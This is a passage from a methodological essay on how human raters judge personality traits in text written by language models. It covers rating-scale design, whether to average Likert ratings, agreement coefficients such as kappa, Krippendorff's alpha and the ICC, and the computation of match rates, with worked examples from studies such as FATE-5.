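| Cannot tell | No such task appears, or the text is too ambiguous (tick which) |

The original item covered two qualities, so raters had no good answer for a character who has a messy desk but never misses a deadline. The new item covers only finishing tasks, and tidiness can have its own item. The revision also removes "highly" because a rater who found the writer fairly reliable could not tell whether to agree. The anchors replace levels of agreement with descriptions of what the writer does, so raters do not need to share a definition of "reliable". The phrase "Going only by this text" discourages raters from assuming that an accountant must be punctual.

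The 3 now has a definite meaning, although it still covers both a mildly careless person and one who is very careful at work and very careless at home. Researchers who need to separate the two could ask raters whether the writer's behaviour changes from one part of the text to another. "Cannot tell" is separate from the numbered points, and the tick box shows whether the text contains no evidence or the rater can't interpret it.

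Behavioural anchors can miss signs of a trait that they don't describe. A narrator who alphabetises her spices but never takes on a task would get "cannot tell", even though most readers would find her conscientious. This is a reason to use several such items, and to keep a plain question such as "How conscientious does the writer seem?" when a study only needs readers' overall impression.

### A persona study with a "non-distinguishable" option

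In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Omni, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku to answer questions about their preferences and outlook in at most five sentences. Each prompt named one Big Five trait, set its level from 1 to 5, defined a low and a high score, and told the model not to mention its traits. Claude sometimes mentioned them anyway, and the researchers masked those references because a rater who reads "as an introvert" doesn't need to infer the trait from the rest of the answer.

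The researchers selected about 288 texts, divided equally among the models, and recruited eight annotators. Three annotators read each text and, using descriptions of the traits, scored how strongly it expressed each one, from −2 (low) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (high). If they couldn't identify a level, they could choose "non-distinguishable". They also picked a reason for each score from a list and highlighted the words that had led to it. The researchers gave the same instructions to an automatic judge. In that version, the reasons are explicit signs, implicit signs and intuition, and the judge must use "non-distinguishable" unless the text contains "substantial, significant, and convincing indicators" of the trait. This strict requirement discourages guessing, but it may also exclude the faint impressions that ordinary readers form.

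The final score for each text came from a vote among its three annotators. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. They calculated it once for whether the text showed the trait at all, and once for four groups: low, neutral, high and non-distinguishable.

| Trait | Agreement on presence | Agreement on the four groups |
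|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Extraversion | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Neuroticism | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The figures for presence are good evidence for the extra option, because annotators largely agreed about which texts gave them no basis for a rating. If they had used "non-distinguishable" only to save effort, they would have used it on different texts. The figures for the four groups do not show whether annotators could tell a strong trait from a mild one on the five-point scale, because the researchers merged −2 with −1 and +1 with +2 before calculating them.

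The option matters for neuroticism, because the automatic judge found no sign of the trait in nearly half of the texts written to express it at some level. On an ordinary five-point scale, raters might have given many of those texts a 3, and the study would have reported moderately neurotic characters when the texts contained no evidence either way.

Molchanova and colleagues used the highlighted words to trace 16% of the language patterns to the prompts, which they could not have done from the scores alone. The annotators never saw the prompts, but some of what they recognised was the developers' own description of the trait, repeated in the generated text. For highly conscientious personas, the most common highlighted nouns included "responsibility", "organization" and "reliability", which could appear in any definition of conscientiousness.

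In the highlights, texts with a neutral score tended to combine the vocabulary of both poles. For conscientiousness, the common words included "structured" and "spontaneous", so a 0 may often mean mixed signals. Molchanova and colleagues concluded that models are better asked for a high or a low level of a trait, since most struggle with anything subtler. If they are right, a nine-point rating scale would have more points than such texts need, however carefully it was labelled.

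### Whether to average the answers

A 4 is higher than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Statisticians call data ordinal if only the order is meaningful, and interval if the steps are also equal. Williams, in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, traces the rules about which calculations suit which kind of data to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Averaging ratings treats the steps as equal. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same ordinal information as 1 to 5. Suppose two raters give one story 4 and 4 and another story 5 and 2. The first story has the higher average with the usual labels (4 to 3.5) but the lower one with the new labels (16 to 21.5).

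Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe another problem, which remains even if the steps are equal. Raters have finer impressions than the scale allows and must round them. Suppose a rater always rounds up. Two stories from one persona prompt both strike her as 3.9 for extraversion, and two from another strike her as 3.1 and 4.1. The first prompt produces more extraversion on average, 3.9 against 3.6. But she rates its stories 4 and 4 and the second prompt's stories 4 and 5, so the second prompt gets the higher average rating, 4.5 against 4. This can happen only when the true averages are less than one point apart, which is common when researchers compare two good prompts. Raters may also use different parts of the scale, and an average then gives more weight to those who spread their ratings widely.

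Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compared average ratings with estimates of which author was better. Ninety crowd workers each read stories written for five prompts by four sizes of GPT-3 and by people. They rated the stories from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one author was a better writer than another. The researchers expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model to tie. The estimated chances matched all five expectations, while the average ratings matched only two.

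The result is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks. The two methods differed in more than the scale, because one asked about stories and the other about authors. The "right" answers were assumptions drawn from earlier work. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, though two of the gaps were not statistically significant. The clearest failure was that the ratings placed the largest model above people.

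Those who defend averages reply that averages rarely mislead in practice. Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, rated sentences about restaurants on six-point scales and reported means, citing methodologists who say that researchers can do so "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* found support for this in real survey data. Tests that assume equal steps between scale points led to the same conclusions as tests that use only the order of the points in practically all cases, which the paper suggests was because the samples were large and the distributions similar. *Development of the SWB-HL*, on a well-being questionnaire for older adults with hearing loss, calculated the average for each of 18 items under both assumptions, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.92.

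The average rating can mislead when a persona study has only three raters per text, or when ratings split, as they may if half the readers take a line as a joke. Five 1s and five 5s have the same average as ten 3s. According to Syiem and Velloso, methodologists still disagree about whether researchers can treat totals over several items as interval data, but largely agree that they should not treat a single item that way. Yet Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of text-generation papers in which 31 of the 38 that used Likert scales assumed equal steps between points, and only one justified the assumption. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* notes that treating ordinal ratings as interval data makes studies that are already too small even less able to detect small differences.

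Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal regression, in the form of a cumulative link model. The model assumes that each rater has a continuous impression and gives a higher rating each time it passes a threshold. It estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps can have any size. For two conditions, the basic equation is

log [P(rating ≤ k) / P(rating > k)] = τₖ − βx

where τₖ is the threshold between k and k + 1, x is 1 for texts with the persona and 0 for texts without it, and β is the persona's effect. Suppose the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5 and the effect is 1.5. Without the persona, the chance of a rating of 4 or 5 is about 38%. With it, the left side becomes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the chance rises to about 73%. A version with an extra term for each rater allows for the fact that some people are more generous than others.

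Few researchers use cumulative link models. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found ten analyses that used them, compared with 71 that used analysis of variance, which relies on averages. The choice of method is unlikely to matter for a difference as large as the three points between the introverted and extraverted settings in *PERSONAGE*, but it could determine which of two prompts is judged better when their ratings differ by a fifth of a point.

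### Sliders, magnitude estimation and comparisons

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest replacing Likert items with a continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100. This removes most of the rounding, but one rater may still use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. Showing all raters the best and worst possible answers would help in translation, where a correct version exists. No single story is the most extroverted one possible, so persona researchers can't anchor the ends of a slider this way.

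In magnitude estimation, raters see a reference text with a value such as 100 and give other texts any number in proportion to it, so a text that seems twice as coherent gets 200. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared this method with Likert items and ranking. Four groups of 40 crowd workers judged the readability and coherence of replies that three models generated for 50 Reddit conversations. One group used a six-point Likert item. Two used magnitude estimation, one with a reference value of 100 throughout and the other with a value that software calculated for each conversation. The last group ranked the replies from best to worst.

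The researchers measured reliability with two versions of the intraclass correlation, one for consistency and one for agreement. If one rater gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the raters are perfectly consistent because the second always scores one point higher, but they do not agree on any score.

| Design | Agreement: readability / coherence | Consistency: readability / coherence | Average time (minutes) |
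|---|---|---|---|
| Likert item, 1 to 6 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.83 | 33 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference always 100 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 42.8 |
| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 43 |
| Best to worst | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 32.5 |

Santhanam and Shaikh write that Likert items gave the lowest consistency and agreement, but their figures support this only for agreement. On consistency, the Likert item tied with ranking for readability and did slightly better for coherence than either ranking or magnitude estimation with a calculated reference. The gap in agreement arises partly because people who rank the same replies all assign the same set of ranks, so none of them can be more generous overall than the others, whereas Likert raters can.

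Agreement may also be high for magnitude estimation because raters stay close to the reference value. With a fixed reference, ratings of readability and coherence correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.10 for the Likert item. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that raters scored both qualities near the reference value. Raters who can't distinguish readability from coherence would probably also struggle to distinguish extraversion from agreeableness, and high agreement would then be a poor reason to choose the method.

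Comparisons spare raters from learning a scale. In best-worst scaling, a rater sees a small set of texts, usually four, and picks the one with the most of the quality and the one with the least. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) explains that this is efficient because, in a set of four, the two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the two middle texts unordered. A text's score is the number of times raters chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of sets it appeared in. A story chosen as most extroverted in five of its eight sets and least extroverted in one scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

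Researchers can also ask raters to choose between two texts and use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into scores. The model assumes that the chance of choosing text A over text B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores, so raters choose A about 73% of the time when its score is one point higher. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which scores from such comparisons were more reliable than direct ratings by experts. But the advantage depends on what raters judge. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found ranking more reliable than Likert items for the coherence of summaries but not for repetition.

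The newest tests used images, and their results differ on whether comparing is faster than rating. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a handful of people took about 60% less time to choose between paintings than to rate them. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found comparisons of captions more reliable than ratings but not clearly faster, probably because reading took up much of the time. Reading would take up even more of the time with 800-word stories, since each comparison requires reading two of them. The number of pairs is a bigger problem, because 40 texts make 780 pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts spent about 7 hours rating paintings from 1 to 5 and about 108 hours comparing them in pairs.

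Comparisons also don't measure the level of the trait. If all four stories in a set are about recluses, one of them is still the most extroverted. Adding texts the model wrote without a persona gives each set a baseline, but researchers still have to ask for a rating to learn whether readers would call the narrator extroverted at all.

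## Agreement between raters and the reliability of their average

Researchers usually ask several people to rate each text, and those people rarely all give the same answer. Researchers can then report inter-rater agreement, which is how closely one person's ratings match another's, and the reliability of the average, which is how closely a new group of raters would reproduce the first group's average. The average of twenty raters can be very reliable even if any two of them often disagree.

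### Agreement on categories

Percentage agreement is the share of texts that two raters put in the same category. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio explain why this figure is not comparable across studies. Two raters who answered at random would agree on half the texts if there were two equally common categories, but on only a third if there were three. They would agree even more often if one category were much more common than the rest.

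Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave each answer in the same proportion but assigned the answers at random. Kappa is negative if the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

Suppose two raters decide whether 100 texts match an extroverted persona. Rater A says "match" for 70 texts and rater B for 60. They both say "match" for 50 and both say "no match" for 20, so they agree on 70%. By chance they would both say "match" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of texts and both say "no match" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, which makes 54%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35. (The counts come from an example by Artstein and Poesio about classifying utterances.)

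Fleiss' kappa works with more than two raters. The observed agreement on a text is the share of pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters say "match" and the third doesn't, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the observed agreement is 0.33. Chance agreement is calculated from all the raters' pooled answers as Aₑ = Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of all answers that fall in category k. The raters can be different people for each text, which suits crowdsourcing, but every text needs the same number of ratings.

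### The prevalence problem

Two raters can agree on 90% of texts and still have a kappa below zero. Suppose they read 100 texts from a model with an extroverted persona, and both say "match" for 90 of them. For five of the others only rater A says "match", and for the last five only rater B does. Each has said "match" 95 times, so

Aₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

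The two raters agreed slightly less often than they would have if they had assigned five "no match" answers at random. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, because it arises when nearly all the texts fall in one category. Persona studies are prone to it, since a successful persona prompt produces mostly matching texts.

The negative kappa points to a real problem, because the two raters never agreed that a text failed to match. We would expect answers like theirs from two careful readers of mostly successful texts, but also from two people who clicked "match" 95 times without reading.

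One response is to use a different coefficient. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, describes Gwet's AC1 as more stable when categories are unbalanced. With two possible answers, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "match" answers. Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives an AC1 of 0.89. Someone who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the raters could tell a match from a mismatch, but the data contain no evidence of this.

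Changing the texts is a better remedy. Suppose the researchers add 100 texts from an introverted persona, and the raters both say "no match" for 90 of these and disagree on the other ten, with each saying "match" for five. They still agree on 90% of all the texts, but each has now said "match" for half of them, so kappa rises to 0.80. Researchers who can't add texts can at least publish the four counts (both "match", both "no match", only A "match", only B "match") so that readers can see the problem.

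### Near misses on a rating scale

Suppose three raters score five stories for the writer's extraversion. If two of them disagree about a story, unweighted kappa counts scores of 4 and 5 as just as large a disagreement as scores of 1 and 5.

| Story | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Library | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Train | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Market | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Party | 5 | 4 | 1 |

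Ben's ratings are all within one point of Ana's, while Carla's put the stories in the reverse order. But Ben and Carla each give the same rating as Ana to only one story, the train. Two people who used each rating once would match on one story in five by chance, so Cohen's kappa with Ana is 0 for both Ben and Carla.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty for the raters' disagreements to the average penalty expected by chance. With linear weights the penalty is the gap between the two ratings, and with quadratic weights it is the square of the gap. Ana and Ben's ratings give a weighted kappa of 0.50 with linear weights and 0.80 with quadratic ones, so a report of weighted kappa needs to include the weights used.

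Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between two ratings of the same text. Dₑ is the average difference between any two ratings in the data set, whichever texts they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two ratings.

Nominal alpha scores the difference between two ratings as 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Ana and Ben differ on four stories out of five, so Dₒ is 0.8. Each value appears twice among their ten ratings, so two ratings picked at random differ 8 times in 9, and Dₑ is 0.889. Alpha is 1 − 0.8 / 0.889 = 0.10. It is also 0.10 for Ana and Carla.

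Interval alpha uses the squared gap between two ratings as their difference. Ana and Ben's average squared gap is still 0.8, but the average for two ratings picked at random is 4.44, so alpha rises to 0.82. Ana and Carla's average squared gap is 8, and their alpha is −0.80.

Ordinal alpha uses only the order of the ratings. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) measures the distance between two values by counting the ratings that lie between them, plus half the ratings at each of the two values, and squaring that count. If raters rarely use 2, it adds little to the distance between 1 and 3. In the invented table every value is equally common, so all steps are equal and ordinal alpha matches interval alpha, at 0.82 for Ana and Ben and −0.80 for Ana and Carla. Ordinal and interval alpha usually differ a little. In Krippendorff's own example, with four observers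 and 12 items, nominal alpha is 0.743, ordinal alpha 0.815 and interval alpha 0.849.

Real ratings show the same effect as Ana's and Ben's. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people scored a university chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. Ordinal alpha was 0.687 but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.519, because the raters often split between 1 and 2. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who compared one study's kappa with another's ordinal alpha might think that one study's raters had been much more careful.

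Researchers can also calculate alpha when some ratings are missing, which makes it convenient for scales with a "cannot tell" option. They can leave those answers out of the ordinal calculation and calculate a separate nominal alpha for whether raters could tell at all. Nominal alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. With two raters, nominal alpha is also close to Cohen's kappa but not identical to it, although James equates the two. In the first 100-text example, Cohen's kappa is 0.348, Fleiss' kappa 0.341 and alpha 0.344.

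### One rater or an average

The intraclass correlation (ICC) describes how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between texts. If T is the variance between texts and E is the variance among ratings of the same text, the reliability of one person's rating is

r₁ = T / (T + E)

For Ana and Ben, an analysis of variance puts T at 2.05 and E at 0.40, so r₁ is 0.84. If the researcher uses the average of k raters instead, individual errors partly cancel out. The variance due to error falls to E/k, while T stays the same:

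rₖ = T / (T + E/k)

Multiplying the top and bottom by k and then dividing both by T + E gives a formula that needs only r₁:

rₖ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For the average of Ana's and Ben's ratings, it gives 2 × 0.84 / 1.84 = 0.91. It assumes that raters make their errors independently. If all of them misread a text in the same way, the error counts as part of T, and adding raters will not remove it.

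Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a well-known set of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had rated how similar the words in each pair were, and researchers have since used only the averages. The ICC was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of 13, as the formula predicts. To check this directly, Wong and Paritosh collected the whole set of ratings twice more. Alpha between the two new sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13.

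They recommend reporting both figures, because the figure for single ratings describes the rating process and the figure for averages describes the data people later use. They also point out that the formula covers averages, but no standard coefficient describes the reliability of a majority vote, which Molchanova and colleagues used to set each text's final score.

The ICC has several versions. James separates designs in which different people rate each text from those in which the same people rate all of them. In the latter case, the researcher must also decide whether to treat the raters as a sample from a larger population or as the only raters of interest. Each version can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of several. With 20 raters, the same data can give an ICC of 0.5 for a single rater and 0.95 for the average, so a reported ICC of 0.95 is hard to interpret without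 knowing which version was used.

| Persona task | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters say whether each text matches | Cohen's kappa, with the four counts |
| Several raters pick the persona from a list | Fleiss' kappa or nominal alpha |
| Two raters use a 1–5 item | Weighted kappa |
| Several raters use a 1–5 item with a "cannot tell" option | Ordinal alpha, plus nominal alpha for whether they could tell |
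| Raters use a slider, or a total over several items | Interval alpha or the ICC for one rater |
| The study reports an average rating for each text | The ICC for an average, alongside the one for a single rater |

In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) examined 135 papers in which people evaluated generated text. Only 24 reported agreement, and nine of those used a coefficient that did not suit the data, such as Fleiss' kappa for interval ratings.

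### The human study in *FATE-5*

The human study in *FATE-5* reported both agreement between individual raters and the reliability of their average ratings. It compared five ways of giving Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, a Big Five profile with a score from 0 to 100 on each trait. In each dialogue, two agents discussed a topic meant to bring out one trait, such as social events for extraversion or a stressful deadline for neuroticism. The researchers used the same ten combinations of profiles and topic for every method, producing 50 dialogues.

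The researchers paid 59 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $3 each to judge 16 or 17 dialogues, so each dialogue was judged by about 20 people and there were 984 evaluations in total. The workers did not know which method had produced a dialogue and saw the agents only as Speaker A and Speaker B. For each dialogue, they read a description of behaviour, such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic", without the name of the trait, and picked the speaker who fitted it better. They could also answer "I don't know". The researchers excluded these answers, 5.2% of the total, from the accuracy figures. The workers then rated the dialogue's naturalness from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

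| Method | How it sets the persona | Trait accuracy (%) | Naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | States the scores in the prompt | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Steering | Adds a direction for each trait to the model's activations | 78.5 | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter | Trains a module to calculate what to add to the activations | 71.2 | 53.6 |
| DPG | Trains a network to adjust some of the model's weights to fit the profile | 69.9 | 66.2 |
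| FATE-5 | Trains an encoder to turn the profile into artificial prompt tokens, then fine-tunes for naturalness | 78.7 | 67.8 |

With steering, workers were right 78.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But steering scored only 20.2 for naturalness, which corresponds to 1.8 on the original five-point scale. So people could often tell which speaker was meant to be more outgoing or more anxious even when they thought the conversation hardly sounded human. On trait accuracy alone, steering would have ranked almost level with the best method.

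Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the choice of speaker (nominal) and 0.45 for naturalness (interval). The researchers also calculated split-half reliability, which was 0.90 for the trait and 0.94 for naturalness. They divided the raters into two halves, correlated the halves' averages across dialogues, and used the Spearman-Brown formula to correct for the smaller number of raters in each half.

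If we treat the alphas as one-rater reliabilities, we can check them against the formula. For naturalness, the formula gives 20 × 0.45 / (1 + 19 × 0.45) = 0.94, which is the reported value. For the trait, it gives 20 × 0.49 / (1 + 19 × 0.49) = 0.95, somewhat above the reported 0.90.

The trait figures would be consistent if alpha described which speaker the workers chose and split-half reliability described whether they chose correctly. Two workers choose different speakers exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the observed disagreement is the same for both measures. If each speaker is the right answer about half the time, chance disagreement about the speaker is 0.5, and an alpha of 0.49 implies observed disagreement of 0.255. But about 74% of the answers were correct, so chance disagreement about correctness is only 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.38. One worker's reliability on correctness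 is then 1 − 0.255 / 0.38 = 0.33, and the formula predicts 0.91 for 20 workers.

A reliability of 0.90 does not make the comparison between methods precise, because the figure applies only to these 50 dialogues and each method contributed only ten. Changing one dialogue from all wrong to all right would raise a method's accuracy by ten points, more than the 8.8-point gap between the best and worst methods.

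We can use the same numbers to estimate the variance of a method's accuracy, which is (T + E/k) / n, where n is the number of dialogues and k is the number of raters per dialogue. Under the assumptions above, T is about 0.06 and E is about 0.13.

| Dialogues per method | Raters per dialogue | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 40 | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5.9 points |

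Doubling the number of dialogues would reduce the error by nearly a third, whereas doubling the number of raters would barely reduce it. The differences between methods may be somewhat more precise than this error suggests, because every method used the same ten profiles and topics. The researchers correctly calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole dialogues. Even so, the study can't rank the five methods by accuracy. It does support the claim that steering made the dialogues much less natural, since steering scored 54 points below prompting.

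### What low agreement means

An alpha of 0.49 is normal for evaluations of generated text. *Consultation Checklists* (2022), a study of computer-written medical notes, cites an earlier survey that found average agreement of 0.3 to 0.5. Agreement is lower in some persona studies, and it was near zero among Jiang and colleagues' readers. Researchers disagree about whether such figures are a fault.

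*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) attributes low agreement to human error, inadequate guidelines or set-up, and ambiguous text. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) adds that there may be no reliable differences between the texts. This could explain some of the disagreement in *FATE-5*. If the target scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about one pair of speakers in five would differ by less than ten points on the trait in question. Readers could split evenly between a speaker at 52 and another at 47 without making a mistake.

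Better procedures have improved agreement in some studies, which supports those who blame low agreement on study design. In *QGEval* (2024), annotators judged computer-generated questions on seven qualities, and alpha ranged from 0.181 to 0.559 in the first round and from 0.427 to 0.800 in the second. *RankME* (2018) objects to attributing inconsistent ratings to individual preferences, and reports that ratings became significantly more consistent when people compared texts on a continuous scale. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, asking raters to highlight the words behind their decision also seems to help. The survey also describes letting annotators discuss their criteria after a first round. This is reasonable as long as they discuss practice texts, because if they discuss the texts they are about to rate, they no longer judge independently and their agreement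 shows only that they reached a compromise.

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), by contrast, warn in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* that a drive for agreement may reward text that is less like natural human language. They found that annotators diverged for reasons that no guideline could remove. The same could easily happen with personas. Suppose a narrator tells a friend bluntly that her business plan will fail. One reader thinks this is unkind, while another thinks that only a good friend would say it. Researchers could raise agreement by instructing raters to treat all criticism as disagreeable, or by dropping such stories from the study, but either choice would favour models that write characters who can be read in only one way.

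Both sides are probably right about different studies, and researchers can often find out which explanation applies to theirs by having raters judge some of the same texts again a few weeks later. A careless rater will often contradict her earlier answers, while a rater who really sees bluntness as kindness will repeat them and keep disagreeing with her colleagues. If clearer instructions then bring her ratings closer to theirs, they had probably understood the question differently. *FATE-5* could not have used this test, because each worker judged each dialogue only once.

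Artstein argues in a later handbook chapter that a single coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between easy and difficult items, and that researchers should use agreement studies to explore such patterns instead of just accepting or rejecting a scheme. A developer would also want to know which traits raters disagree on, because an overall alpha of 0.49 could mean moderate agreement on all five traits, or near-perfect agreement on extraversion and almost none on openness.

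### Correlation instead of agreement

In 2019, Amidei and colleagues proposed a different solution, which was to report a correlation alongside an agreement coefficient. They argued that people judging language can hold different but equally valid opinions, so being consistent relative to one another matters more than giving the same rating. Santhanam and Shaikh's separate figures for agreement and consistency reflect the same distinction.

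Amidei and colleagues' best evidence came from 5,822 image descriptions that three experts had rated from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which is too low to be reliable by a common rule of thumb. But when the experts disagreed, the third systematically rated higher than the second, and the second higher than the first. The correlation, measured with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, was 0.98.

Gamma is the number of pairs of texts that two raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the sum of the two numbers. It leaves out every pair in which either rater gave the texts equal ratings. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlation coefficients. It can also be very misleading when most ratings are tied. In the prevalence example, the two raters agreed on 90 of 100 texts but have a gamma of −1, because every untied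 pair consists of one text that only A accepted and one that only B accepted. The same effect may explain why two judges in another of Amidei and colleagues' data sets had a perfect negative correlation on a two-point scale.

Krippendorff, quoted by Amidei and colleagues, makes the more fundamental objection that correlation shows whether one rater's scores predict another's, whereas reliability requires the scores to be the same. Whether this matters for persona ratings depends on how the researcher will use them. If the claim is that one prompt produces more extroverted stories than another, a strict rater and a lenient one can both support it, and correlation is a fair test. But if the researcher counts every 4 and 5 as a match, a story that gets a 3 from the strict rater and a 4 from the lenient one matches only according to the lenient rater. The match rate then depends on which rater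 the researcher recruited, however well their scores correlate.

### Fixed cut-offs

The rule of thumb comes from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as news reports. Krippendorff treated a coefficient of at least 0.80 as good, allowed tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and discarded anything lower. Computational linguists adopted the rule after an influential 1996 paper recommended kappa to them. On another popular scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate" and those from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial". The alpha of 0.49 in *FATE-5* is therefore moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but low enough to discard the ratings under Krippendorff's rule.

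Amidei and colleagues call the choice of scale arbitrary and dependent on the task. Small differences can also put similar ratings on opposite sides of a cut-off. In *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked profiles of people's interests against their social media posts. Alpha was 0.72 for whether to accept an interest and 0.63 for whether it was long-standing or recent. A strict cut-off of 0.67 would keep the first set of judgements and discard the second, although the sample rated by more than one annotator had only 40 users. Artstein and Poesio describe earlier work showing that the same data can fall above or below 0.67 depending on whether chance agreement is calculated by Cohen's method or the pooled one.

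It is also unclear whether the cut-offs apply to one rater or to an average. The trait judgements in *FATE-5* fail at 0.49 for one rater but pass at 0.90 for the average. Wong and Paritosh raise this question without settling it. In practice, researchers often cite the cut-offs without applying them strictly. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) cites 0.667 as the lowest conceivable limit and concedes that some of its own agreement was not very strong, but uses the judgements anyway, arguing that detailed judgements are worth some loss of agreement.

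*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), a study of computer-written stories, rejects any fixed threshold for rater agreement as long as researchers report their methods in detail. This seems the better policy if they also say what the ratings are for. A game studio that wants to know how players on average see a character can accept low agreement between individuals if it asks enough players. A team that plans to have one person check each text needs higher agreement, because each result will depend on a single rater.

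### Agreement on a shared stereotype

High agreement does not show that ratings are valid. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Suppose an accountant's monologue mentions no task that she has finished, but twenty readers all rate it 5 for conscientiousness because they expect accountants to be careful. The raters agree perfectly, and another twenty people with the same expectation would produce the same average.

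The formulas can't detect this, because they compare raters only with one another. In *FATE-5*, a dialogue would raise alpha by the same amount whether 18 of 20 workers picked the right speaker or the wrong one. Instructions that oversimplify can create the same false confidence, since raters who follow them will agree about whatever they cover. James adds that groups of similar experts may agree closely while reinforcing one another's biases. Recruiting raters from different backgrounds can show whether their agreement depends on an assumption that only some of them share, but it will not reveal a stereotype that they all hold.

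## Turning ratings into a match rate

A match rate is the share of ratings, or of texts, that a study counts as showing the target trait. Some papers call it accuracy, others alignment rate or detection rate. The same set of ratings can produce very different match rates, because there are several reasonable ways to turn a rating on a five-point scale into a yes or a no.

### From a table of ratings to a percentage

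Suppose a model with an extraverted persona writes ten stories, and five readers rate each narrator's extraversion from 1 to 5. The researcher sets the cut-off at 4, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as matches. She must also decide whether to count 3s as misses, give them half a point or exclude them. A 3 may mean "average", "mixed" or "no idea", so no single treatment suits every 3.

She can keep the 50 ratings separate or pool each story's five ratings into one verdict, by average or majority. She then averages across the stories. Every story counts equally if all have the same number of ratings. But if one story has 20 ratings and the others have five, averaging over all the ratings gives that story four times the weight of any other.

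| Story | Ratings | Average | 4s and 5s | 3s | 1s and 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5, 4, 3, 4, 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4, 2, 4, 5, 4 | 3.8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 4, 4, 2, 3, 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
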